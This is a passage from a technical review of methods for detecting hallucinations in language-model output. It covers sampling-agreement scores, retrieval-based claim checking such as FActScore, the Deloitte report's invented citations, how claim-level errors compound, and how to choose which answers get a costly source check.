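Sampling-agreement checks look for uncertainty by having the model answer more than once. They would have flagged DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for one birthday.

SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, compares an answer with further samples from the same model and treats contradictions as a warning. One version uses an entailment check to find them. Semantic entropy, published in 2024, groups the samples by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. Two answers belong together if an entailment check finds that each supports the other. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, semantic entropy is

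H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose a model writes that Payne-Gaposchkin was born in 1903, and someone then asks it five times when she was born. The answers are "1900", "In 1900", "She was born in 1900", "1903" and "1898". The first three form one group and the other two each form their own, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy H is 1.37 bits. H would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning and 2.32 if each had a different one.

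Semantic entropy gives one score for the whole set of samples, so it doesn't indicate which answer is wrong. A simplified version of SelfCheckGPT would score the original answer by the share of samples that contradict it. Four of the five samples contradict 1903, so its score is 0.8. If the original answer had been 1900, only two would contradict it and the score would be 0.4. The majority is right in this example, but if three samples had said 1903, that wrong answer would have scored 0.4.

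The main weakness of sampling agreement is that it misses errors the model repeats in every sample. If the model wrongly answers 1903 every time, the semantic entropy is 0 and no sample contradicts the answer. This could happen if its training text repeated the wrong date. The method finds errors that vary from sample to sample, as guesses about an unknown birthday tend to.

Some studies with favourable results exclude consistent errors by design. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) had ten small models answer 200 questions about recurring events, 150 times each, and found that the embeddings of correct answers lay closer together than those of false ones. But they kept only questions that a model sometimes answered correctly, to study failures to retrieve facts the model had learned. A model that gave the same wrong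 answer 150 times would also have produced a tight cluster. With 30 to 50 labelled answers per question, the researchers could classify the rest with an F1 above 0.9, but labelling those answers requires already knowing the correct one.

Sampling can also raise false alarms. Halperin (2025), in *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection*, points out that semantic entropy may flag a question that has many good answers. For example, a model asked what Payne-Gaposchkin is known for might mention the composition of stars in one sample and her work on variable stars in another. Halperin's own method also rewords the question several times and samples answers to each version. This could expose an error that depends on the wording, but not one that the model makes with every wording.

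Long answers are harder to compare because each sample may mention different facts or put them in a different order. In *Zero-Resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-Based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2025) break each sample into triples such as (Payne-Gaposchkin, born in, 1903). They link related triples into a graph to compare facts in context, then have a language model try to reconstruct the triples as a further check. They report better detection than earlier methods. However, the graph only improves how facts are matched between samples, so a false triple that appears in all of them would still count as consistent.

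Results for sampling agreement vary widely even on one dataset. On CoQA, Villani and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.64 for SelfCheckGPT with Llama 3 8B and 0.69 with GPT-4o-mini. Bazarova and colleagues report 0.86 for Mistral 7B and 0.66 for Llama 2 7B with only one extra sample. Shapiro and colleagues quote 0.91 from a later version of that work. The studies differ in their models, samples and labels, so it is unclear from these figures which difference matters most.

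Extra samples don't guarantee better detection than token probabilities. For GPT-4o-mini, the Calibrated Entropy Score, which needs only one answer, had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all eight sets of questions. For Llama 3 8B, it had a higher AUROC on five of the eight.

### Using a detector on new subjects and models

A detector trained on one set of questions is usually less accurate on another. Zhao, Yu and Zhao trained HIVE on TriviaQA and tested it on two other sets of short factual questions, using answers from the same diffusion model. Its AUROC was 0.853 on one set and 0.808 on the other, compared with 0.918 and 0.857 for versions trained on those sets. The text-only control's AUROC fell more, from 0.894 to 0.825 and from 0.836 to 0.757. Hidden states therefore helped on unfamiliar questions too, but all three sets are similar in form, so this is a milder test than moving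 from multiplication questions to history questions.

TOHA may transfer more easily because less of it has to be learned. Bazarova and colleagues found that the same four attention heads in Mistral 7B, and the same three in Llama 2 7B, separated faithful from unfaithful answers well on each of three datasets. Heads chosen on one set of news summaries worked about as well on another set. The heads still have to be chosen separately for each model.

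A detector trained on one model can lose most of its usefulness on another. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the HALT detector trained on Llama 3.1 8B to probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54. When they applied the detector trained on Qwen to Llama, it fell from 0.63 to 0.51, the score expected from random guessing in proportion to the labels. Uncertainty appears differently in the two models' probabilities, so a pattern that accompanies errors in one may be normal in the other. Retraining takes only minutes on a single processor, but the user has to know it is needed. If a provider replaces the model behind its interface without notice, the detector will keep producing scores that look the same as before.

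## Checking claims against retrieved sources

Comparing the Payne-Gaposchkin biography with an encyclopedia would reveal its wrong birth year. A retrieval check makes this comparison for every claim in an answer. It can catch a falsehood that the model repeats with full confidence, but only if the checker finds the right passage and reads both the claim and the passage correctly.

### One answer, step by step

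Suppose a model writes:

> Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin was born in Wendover, England, in 1903. She showed that stars consist mostly of hydrogen, and she often walked in the Chilterns.

The checker starts by splitting the answer into atomic claims, short statements that can each be true or false. A language model usually does this, following instructions and a few examples. Each claim also has to make sense alone. A search engine can't tell who "she" is, so the checker replaces the pronoun with the name. It then searches for evidence on each claim and selects the passages most likely to bear on it. Finally, an entailment classifier or a language model compares the claim with those passages. The result might look like this:

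| Claim | Evidence found | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Payne-Gaposchkin was born in Wendover, England. | An encyclopedia entry gives Wendover as her birthplace. | Supported |
| Payne-Gaposchkin was born in 1903. | The same entry gives 10 May 1900. | Contradicted |
| Payne-Gaposchkin showed that stars consist mostly of hydrogen. | The entry credits her with this finding. | Supported |
| Payne-Gaposchkin often walked in the Chilterns. | No passage mentions it. | Undecided |

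How to combine the labels depends on their purpose. For comparing models, the share of supported claims is useful, which here is two out of four, or 50%. A strict rule that accepts an answer only if every claim is supported would reject this one. Someone correcting the text needs the separate labels, which show that the birth year needs to be changed and that the claim about the walks needs to be sourced or removed.

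The share also depends on how the checker splits the text. If it separated "born in Wendover" from "born in England", three of five claims would have support and the score would rise to 60% for the same answer. *DecMetrics* (2025) makes this point about claim splitting in general. Loops can distort the score too. The original biography repeated its true sentence about hydrogen three times, and counting every copy would raise the score.

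### FActScore and its successors

The procedure became standard through Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. For an answer y with a set of atomic claims A, and a knowledge source C, the score is

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / |A|.

A model's FActScore is the share of claims in a response that the knowledge source supports, averaged over the prompts the model answers. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The FActScore paper checks biographies against Wikipedia because they meet these conditions reasonably well.

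FActScore tested three systems by having them write biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected a model's list of the claims in each biography and checked the relevant ones against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in those of PerplexityAI, which could search the web. The annotators labelled claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Two annotators labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system. An automatic checker that differs from the labels on one claim in ten may therefore be about as reliable as a second annotator.

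The automatic version retrieves passages from Wikipedia, puts them before the claim and asks a language model "True or False?" Min and colleagues report an error below 2% in estimating a system's average score, but the error rate on individual claims can be much higher. Suppose 60 of 100 claims have support, and a checker wrongly accepts ten of the 40 unsupported claims and wrongly rejects ten of the supported ones. Its estimated score is still the correct 60% because the mistakes cancel out, even though a fifth of its labels are wrong.

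Even the error in the average is below 2 points only when the better version of the checker is chosen for each system. The table compares several automatic judges with the annotators. The last two come from *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which repeated the test with open models.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
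| ChatGPT without sources | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA 7B with passages and a word-probability test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| Gemma with retrieved passages | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| Olmo with retrieved passages | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% |

Without sources, ChatGPT accepted most of the claims that InstructGPT and ChatGPT had made up. Retrieved passages prevented most of these mistakes. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than LLaMA did, but it erred mainly by accepting unsupported ones, so it overestimated the systems' average accuracy. LLaMA made errors in both directions, and these largely cancelled out in the averages for two of the three systems.

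Olmo's scores were up to 24.6 points too high, but it ranked the systems correctly, as did every other judge in the table except the one without sources. Lage and Ostermann then scored ten models, using Olmo to split the text into claims and Gemma to judge them. The scores correlated above 0.99 with those from both original versions, but their levels were very different. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% and 59.9% with the original versions and 50.1% with the open one. A FActScore can therefore be used to rank models, but a score such as 73% means little unless the checker is named.

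*ElementCheck* (2026) summarises how later systems changed particular steps. SAFE replaced the fixed copy of Wikipedia with web searches, so it can check claims about subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle, which matters for answers that mix facts with advice or opinion. VeriFastScore uses one model trained to extract and judge all the claims in about a single pass after the evidence has been retrieved. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and reads longer stretches of web documents instead of search snippets. It also skips the search for some claims when a model is already confident about them. This saves money, but a widely repeated falsehood could pass without being checked against a source.

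### Whether a cited work exists and what it supports

A citation implies that a work exists and that it supports the sentence citing it. A library catalogue search can usually confirm whether the work exists, but checking whether it supports the sentence requires reading the work. The presence of a citation is poor evidence of either. In biographies generated by PerplexityAI, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

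A report by the consulting firm Deloitte for the Australian government cited research that doesn't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025). The report, dated 4 July 2025, reviewed the system that automatically penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) replaced it with a version dated 26 September, describing the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes".

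According to correspondence later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and it acknowledged that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. On five of its pages, the report cited a 2021 book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, and gave exact page numbers for the book. According to a journalist's enquiry to the department, Crawford confirmed that the book does not exist, though she had written blog posts with similar titles and another book about the rule of law. The false reference had the same form as a genuine one, so no structural signal would have distinguished them.

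The checker should search for the work itself, in a catalogue or on its publisher's website, because other texts may repeat a false reference. Anyone who searched the web for Crawford's supposed book could have found it cited in a government report.

Another reference shows why it is necessary to apply the harder test of whether a source supports the claim. The report cited an article by Terry Carney with the right journal, year, volume and issue but the wrong title. An exact title search would miss the article, while a search of the journal issue would find it, but neither search would show what the article argues. The journalist's enquiry alleged that Deloitte had cited it to justify principles of modular system design, when the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. If the allegation is right, the reference would pass the existence test once the title was corrected, but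 the article still wouldn't support the sentence that cites it.

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. But Christopher Rudge, the academic who first identified the errors, pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. This suggested to him that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. The writers may instead have known the subject and looked for references afterwards. Readers can't tell which explanation is right from a list of real titles. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 with further corrections, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

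Mondaq's *AI Slop v Fair Work Commission* describes a clearer mismatch that an Australian employment tribunal encountered in 2026. An applicant whose submissions had been prepared with AI cited *Ponce v DJT Staff Management* as a case about a safety adviser at a labour-hire company. The case exists, but it concerns a traffic controller employed directly by a traffic management company. Checking that the case existed would not have revealed the error, which could be found only by reading the decision.

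### Where the steps fail

Splitting a passage into separate claims can remove the context that a claim needs. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that received a passage about Java tea, a herbal diuretic, and produced the claim "It is traditionally used to manage conditions such as edema". A search engine cannot identify "it" from that claim alone.

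Splitting can also break a link between two facts. Given the claim that someone moved to Nashville at the age of 14, a checker might separately confirm a move to Nashville and a move at 14. Both could be true of someone who moved to Nashville at 20. *FLEEK* (Fatahi Bayat, Qian and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping the details of one event together and searching for "To which city did Taylor Swift move to at the age of 14?" *DecMetrics* warns that the splitter may also change a detail, such as a birth date. If the change happens to correct the date, the checker gives the answer credit for a fact it got wrong.

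Modern models rarely misstate an answer when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, and 13 (3.2%) needed surrounding text to make sense. The answers covered biographies, science and geography, so a contract or a medical record could be harder to split.

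The search may miss the evidence or return a passage about something else. For one claim about Java tea, Boonsanong and colleagues' checker found a passage about unflavoured black tea. Of the 30 wrong verdicts they traced to a cause, 16 came from retrieval, eight from faulty claims and six from faulty judgement. Some websites had blocked the checker or had pages it couldn't read, and a better language model would not fix those problems.

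Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, by contrast, found that about 49% of their 2023 tool's errors arose during extraction. The tool used GPT-3 and turned sentences into a stricter format than ordinary short claims. Both analyses examined only 30 mistakes, so they are more useful for listing what to check than for estimating which step fails most.

Outdated evidence can make a correct answer look wrong or a wrong answer look correct. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues illustrate their tool by changing "Taylor Swift is 30 years old" to 33. The original sentence would have been true three years earlier, and the correction became false on her next birthday. A checker needs the dates of both the claim and the evidence for any fact that changes, such as an age, an office-holder or a price.

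The source may also be wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article whose table correctly listed one award for the director of the film *Kick*, while its text credited the film with several. A checker's verdict would depend on which passage it retrieved. Using more sources helps if their errors are independent. But the tool built by Boonsanong and colleagues counts every piece of evidence equally, so three websites that copied the same mistake would outweigh two correct ones. Users can exclude individual sources or whole categories such as blogs, but this helps only if they can recognise the unreliable ones.

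An entailment check can miss errors about who did what to whom, even when it has the right passage. Suppose the source contains "Canberra replaced Melbourne as the seat of Parliament" and the answer contains "Melbourne replaced Canberra as the seat of Parliament". The sentences use the same words, but the second is false. Hashemifar, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints*, identify swapped roles and wrong relations as errors that entailment can miss. Their system also extracts triples such as (Melbourne, replaced, Canberra) and compares them with a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the same form. This works only if the extraction preserves the order and the graph contains the relevant fact.

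A checker may treat "not found" as "false". FActScore labels a relevant claim "Not-supported" whether Wikipedia contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Of 30 such claims from PerplexityAI that Min and colleagues examined, 13 were each contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia. Annotators rejected seven others after finding no support on the page. Three were mislabeled, including the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which Wikipedia supports on the newspaper's page but not on his.

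A claim's absence from a source is stronger evidence against the claim if the source would normally include it. Neither the page for the actress Julia Faye nor the page for the 1934 film *Cleopatra* mentions the other, which is a fair reason to doubt that the film was one of her notable ones. The page for the actor Kang Ji-hwan doesn't mention donations to charity, but a short biography could easily omit them.

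Some newer systems still don't separate answers that the evidence contradicts from answers that it leaves open. Hashemifar and colleagues diagnose a "wrong response" in both cases, although on one of their datasets they use the label "Unverified" when the evidence doesn't settle the claim. With a separate label, users know whether to correct a statement or keep searching.

### How small error rates add up

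A checker can be right about nearly every claim and still reject most correct answers. Suppose it passes each true claim with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all the claims in an answer containing 20 true ones is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent. An entirely correct answer with 20 claims would then get one false flag on average, and 64% of such answers would get at least one. ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study had about 35 claims each, and only 17% of entirely correct answers of that length would get no flags. For 90% of correct 20-claim answers to get no flags, the checker would have to pass 99.5% of true claims.

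Suppose one of the 20 claims is false and the checker catches false claims 90% of the time. It flags at least one claim in 96% of such answers, compared with 64% of fully correct ones. A flag on the whole answer is therefore a poor way to tell good answers from bad ones, even though the labels on individual claims are quite accurate.

In practice, the checker's errors are probably correlated. If it can't find a page about an obscure person, it may flag every claim about that person and few claims about anyone else. At the same average error rate, more correct answers would then pass without any flags than if the errors were independent, and the false flags would fall on a few answers.

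Averaging keeps a single wrong flag from deciding a sentence's result, but it can also hide a false claim. Boonsanong and colleagues score a sentence by the share of its evidence that supports its claims. The sentence "Payne-Gaposchkin was born in Wendover in 1903" makes two claims, one about the place and one about the year. If three pieces of evidence are retrieved for each, and all three support the place but none supports the year, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. Their evaluation uses a threshold of 0.3, so the sentence would pass.

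### Measured accuracy

Boonsanong and colleagues tested their tool on FavaBench, a set of about 1,000 answers by ChatGPT and Llama 2 in which people had marked the errors. The tool detected sentences with errors with an F1 of 0.84 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.87 on Llama 2's. GPT-4 did much worse when asked to find the errors, even with retrieved Wikipedia text.

The choice of search method had a large effect. F1 fell to 0.46 and 0.47 with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and was 0.84 and 0.86 with an embedding model other than the best one. The researchers used these experiments to choose the tool's default settings, so its performance on new material may be somewhat lower. F1 also doesn't show how many correct sentences the tool flags.

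*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares six families of detection methods, from counting shared words to asking GPT-4 for a verdict. The study covers 37 language models, but it compares the methods with human labels on only two existing datasets, Begin and HaluEval. Both datasets supply the relevant source text, so these results measure how well the methods judge text against a source and do not account for retrieval failures.

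The table compares GPT-4 with Critic, an entailment classifier trained on dialogues. The figures are weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for good and bad answers, weighted by how common each type of answer is. Random guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.56.

| Human-labelled set | GPT-4 | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU dialogues | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Begin, Topical-Chat dialogues | 0.71 | 0.74 |
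| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| HaluEval, dialogues | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Critic did well on the Begin dialogues but no better than guessing on HaluEval. GPT-4 was more consistent, but its score of 0.74 is far from agreement with people. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may judge better. The HaluEval results also concern false answers that a model was asked to write.

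The "mirage" arises when most answers in a test set are bad. On two of the Begin sets, two of the methods labelled every answer a hallucination. Their correct verdicts overlapped heavily with those of GPT-4 and Critic, so they looked competent without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

Checks can also guide repairs in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which retrieve documents before they answer. Hashemifar and colleagues use entailment and the knowledge graph to diagnose what went wrong, then choose a repair, such as rewording the question or reordering the passages. They tested this on 2,000 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and 1,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several documents. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers.

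| Method | FEVER, correct labels | HotpotQA, exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval | 56.3% | 36.2% |
| Retrieve more passages every time | 61.8% | 40.6% |
| Diagnose and repair, LinUCB version | 60.8% | 39.8% |
| Diagnose and repair, Thompson sampling version | 61.5% | 40.4% |

The two diagnostic versions differ in how they learn which repair to choose. Both improved on basic retrieval, but always retrieving more passages did slightly better on both datasets. It beat the better diagnostic version by only about six claims on FEVER and two questions on HotpotQA, so the methods are effectively tied. That diagnostic version was a little faster than retrieving more passages on FEVER (1.14 seconds compared with 1.35) but slower on HotpotQA (2.37 compared with 1.52). These results support giving the model more evidence. They provide little evidence that the diagnosis itself improved accuracy,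 and they don't measure how often the diagnosis was right.

### What a pass establishes

A "supported" label means that the checker judged a claim to agree with the evidence it consulted. A false statement can pass this check only if the claim extracted from it changed its meaning, the passage doesn't support the claim, or the passage is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that among the claims that pass, splitting the text into claims changed the meaning of 3%, the judge wrongly found support for 5%, and the source was wrong about 2%. Then at most 10% of the passed claims come from false statements. A better judge can remove only part of this risk, because it doesn't correct splitting errors or wrong sources.

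In the FEVER results, responses with basic retrieval scored 91.7% on an automatic measure of faithfulness to the retrieved passages, but only 56.3% of the labels were correct. A response can follow its passages closely and still be wrong if those passages are incomplete or about the wrong thing.

An answer can also pass every check and still leave out important information. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England whose claims are accurate. It explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen.

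## Choosing which answers to send to a source check

A full source check takes many steps even for one answer. In the version described in *HalluScan* (2026), a program retrieves five passages for each atomic claim and runs an entailment check on each passage, so an answer with 20 claims needs 100 comparisons. *HalluScan* rates this as the most thorough of its methods and the most computationally demanding. Anyone who can't run it on every answer has to choose which ones to check, and a signal that takes less computation might help them choose.

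| Method | What it consults | Errors it can reach | Cost | What it means if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop detector | The text | Errors in answers that also loop | Almost nothing | The text doesn't repeat itself |
| Topic-drift measure | The text and the prompt | Errors in passages that leave the subject | One embedding per sentence | The text stays on its subject |
| Embedding geometry | The question, the answer, and a source or a set of good answers | Foreign material, but few within-frame errors | Two or three embeddings | The answer resembles good answers |
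| Internal-state detector | Probabilities, hidden states or attention | Errors that leave a trace in the model's state, such as uncertainty | Little extra computation, but often labelled training data | The model processed the answer much as it does a true one |
| Sampling-agreement check | More answers from the same model | Errors that vary between samples | Several extra answers | The model repeats its answer, right or wrong |
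| Retrieval check | Outside evidence | Errors that the evidence contradicts | A search and several comparisons per claim | The evidence appeared to support every claim |

The check in the last row takes less compute when the right document is already available. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a checker that uses a language model only once, to read an answer of up to 512 tokens. An entailment model with 435 million parameters then makes every comparison with the source.

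*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) found that different detectors did best on different kinds of error. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, detectors based on uncertainty or hidden states beat one that altered keywords. Checking against evidence became highly competitive when reference information was available. The paper also sorts errors after the fact by their probable cause, but cautions that these categories aren't meant for choosing a detector for each answer.

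### A worked example

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and a source check catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. Checking all 1,000 answers would flag 80 bad ones and 90 good ones.

Now suppose that a structural score with an AUROC of 0.60 selects the answers to check. If the scores of good and bad answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

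d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Here d is 0.36. A threshold 0.84 standard deviations above the average good answer flags 20% of the good answers. It is only 0.48 above the average bad answer, so it flags 31% of the bad ones. The score therefore selects 31 bad answers and 180 good ones, a precision of 15%, when choosing at random would give 10%.

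| Answers checked | Number | Bad answers among them | Errors found | Good answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Random choice | 211 | 21 | 17 | 19 |
| Selected by a score with AUROC 0.60 | 211 | 31 | 25 | 18 |
| Random choice | 263 | 26 | 21 | 24 |
| Selected by a score with AUROC 0.90 | 263 | 83 | 67 | 18 |

Selecting answers with the weak score finds eight more errors than selecting them at random, but 75 errors remain undetected, 69 of them in answers that are never sent to the source check. Even a perfect source check of the selected answers would find only 31 errors. Selecting with the strong score finds most of the errors that checking every answer would find, with about a quarter of the work.

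Scoring also takes resources. A random check finds 0.08 errors on average, so finding 25 errors takes about 314 random checks. With the weak score, it takes 211 checks, but all 1,000 answers must be scored first. The weak score therefore beats random choice only if scoring an answer takes less than about a tenth of the resources needed to check one. For the strong score, the limit is 57%. An embedding score should easily stay under the lower limit, but a method that samples five more long answers may not.

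Lowering the threshold catches more errors but sends more answers to the source check, and how many more depends heavily on the score. *Fast, High-Recall Hallucination Flagging in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis proposal from LMU Munich, suggests a low-compute gate that catches at least 90% of hallucinations. In the example, reaching 90% requires sending 830 of the 1,000 answers to the source check with the weak score, and about 358 with the strong score.

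### When both checks miss the same errors

The example assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, so the source check catches 80% of the bad answers whichever ones the score selects. This could easily be false. For example, a fluent answer that swaps the roles of two people has no structural fault, and an entailment check can miss the swap too.

Suppose the 20 errors that the source check misses are all among the 69 that the weak score misses. The source check then catches all 31 errors it receives, instead of 25. Someone who measured the source check only on the selected answers would conclude that it catches every error, but it would catch only 49 of the 69 errors in the unselected answers, or 71%. If all 20 were instead among the 31 selected, the two checks together would find only 11 errors.

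Overlapping mistakes do more harm when a system runs both checks on every answer and flags an answer if either check indicates an error. If the mistakes were independent, the system would miss about 14 errors. If the structural score also misses all 20 errors that the source check misses, the system misses 20.

In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025), Su, Lin and colleagues measured how far detectors' mistakes overlap. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B answer short factual questions, then tested 13 detectors based on uncertainty, internal states or repeated answers, and four that retrieved evidence from Wikipedia. When a detector of one type was wrong, a detector of the other type was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another detector of the same type.

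If two detectors' mistakes were independent, this figure would equal their average accuracy. Most of the AUROCs were between 0.5 and 0.8, so an average accuracy near 63% is plausible. Su and colleagues conclude that the two types are complementary, but the result may show only that their mistakes are close to independent. None of these detectors used the form of the text alone, so the study doesn't show whether the worked example's assumption holds for structural scores.

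### Selecting by the model's uncertainty

The best evidence on choosing which answers to check comes from adaptive retrieval, in which a system decides for each question whether to look anything up. The retrieved passages help the model write an answer rather than check a finished one, but the choice of when to search is similar.

*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared selecting questions by confidence with selecting them at random. A Qwen3 model first answered each question from memory, and its confidence was the average log-probability of that answer. The study covered seven settings with about 2,000 questions each, and the budget was an average of half a passage per question. Giving passages to the questions with the least confident answers raised accuracy by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points over the best simple policy, which was usually random selection.

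They also show what the gain depends on. If D is the change in correctness that retrieval brings for a question (1, 0 or −1), then

gain over random selection = Cov(selected, D),

where "selected" is 1 if the system retrieves for that question and 0 otherwise. The formula fits the worked example if D is 1 for an error that the source check would catch and 0 for any other answer. The covariance for the weak score is 0.025 − 0.211 × 0.08, or about 0.008, which is the difference of eight errors per 1,000 answers. A selection signal therefore has to identify the answers that a check would improve, which are not always the answers most likely to be wrong.

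Retrieval can also make a correct answer wrong. When the researchers searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages for TriviaQA questions, reading five passages corrected 14.7% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers and spoiled 13.2%. In that setting, selection gained 5.1 points even with an allowance of two passages per question. When each question came with its own small pool of passages, which usually contained the answer, reading five passages spoiled at most 3.7% of answers, and selection gained at most 1.1 points once the allowance reached one passage per question. A source check can do similar harm if a system automatically tries to correct every answer the check flags. In the worked example, checking every answer would put 90 correct answers at risk, compared with 18 if only the selected answers were checked.

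Confidence was useful for deciding whether to retrieve, but not how much to read. It separated helpful from harmful retrieval with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74 for the step from no passage to one, but only 0.44 to 0.58 for the step from one passage to five. With the small pools, reading two or three passages for every question did at least as well as selection. Similarly, Hashemifar and colleagues found that always retrieving more passages matched a system that diagnosed each failure.

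Accounting for time changed the result again, because answering from memory took nearly as long as answering with one passage, and the adaptive system had to do it for every question. When Dong and colleagues allowed both approaches the same time, the adaptive system did worse in four of the seven settings and better in the three where it skipped retrieval for most questions. A source check on a finished answer avoids some of this added time, because the answer already exists and its token probabilities may be available.

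*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 methods, including sampling disagreement, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. One simple method retrieves when sampled answers share little wording. The table gives the share of correct answers on four of the datasets.

| Questions | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Retrieve when samples differ | Average searches per question |
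|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 64.6% | 0.22 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.0% | 0.95 |

On Natural Questions, retrieving for a random 58% of questions would get about 47.5% right, so disagreement was a useful guide to which questions needed retrieval. On SQuAD and HotpotQA, the method retrieved for almost every question and saved very little. The savings on Natural Questions may also be smaller than they look, because the study doesn't seem to count the extra samples separately. It reports 1.6 model calls per question, which equals one answer plus the 0.58 that needed retrieval. Rowen, a more elaborate method that compares answers across languages or models, made about 30 to 55 calls per question and got 49.4% right, slightly less than always retrieving.

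*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) uses disagreement to decide when to consult a second language model. This saved up to 28% of the computation while keeping 95% of the largest possible improvement, although setting the thresholds required a validation set. However, a second model isn't a source, and consulting it won't reveal a false statement that both models learned.

### Combining uncertainty with retrieved evidence

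A system can also use uncertainty after the source check instead of before it. Su and colleagues first retrieved evidence and had a language model judge whether it supported or contradicted the answer. If it did neither, the system used the entropy of the model's own predictions. They compared this with a plain average of the two scores. The table gives the mean AUROC over six sets of questions, calculated from their results.

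| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Retrieval check alone | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Retrieval check, then entropy if evidence is lacking | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The fallback helps because a checker without evidence may still give a verdict. One answer credited the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.* to Michel Legrand and Al Burton. The checker accepted this answer when the search found nothing relevant, but rejected it when the search found a passage naming Barry De Vorzon. Entropy, however, raised a false alarm on the correct statement that John Ford directed *Stagecoach*. Su and colleagues attribute this to the many ways the model could have phrased the answer.

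In two of the 12 pairings of a model with a question set, a single detector beat all five combined methods that the researchers tried. On one question set that required linking two facts, the fallback system was no better than chance for Qwen. The fallback system also searches for evidence on every answer, so it improves accuracy without reducing the number of source checks.

### Selecting by claim type or stakes

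Another option is to check every answer that contains a name, date, number or citation. Structural scores have difficulty with Canberra and Sydney, but this rule would send both answers to the source check. The rule is efficient only if such claims are false more often than others. In the worked example, it would do better than the weak score if more than 15% of the selected answers contained an error.

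The theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts more errors about obscure birthdays than about country capitals, but a rule that selects every proper name would send both kinds of answer to a source check. Citations are good candidates for a separate rule because searching a catalogue for the cited work takes little effort.

Two designs build on such distinctions. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes HaluGate, in which a small classifier skips the check for requests such as creative writing, coding and brainstorming. Any factual request that the classifier mistakes for one of these goes unchecked. The LMU proposal would give particular weight to the model's uncertainty at names and numbers, but it is a plan without results. Neither design has evidence comparable to that from the adaptive-retrieval experiments, which tested selection against random choice with the same budget.

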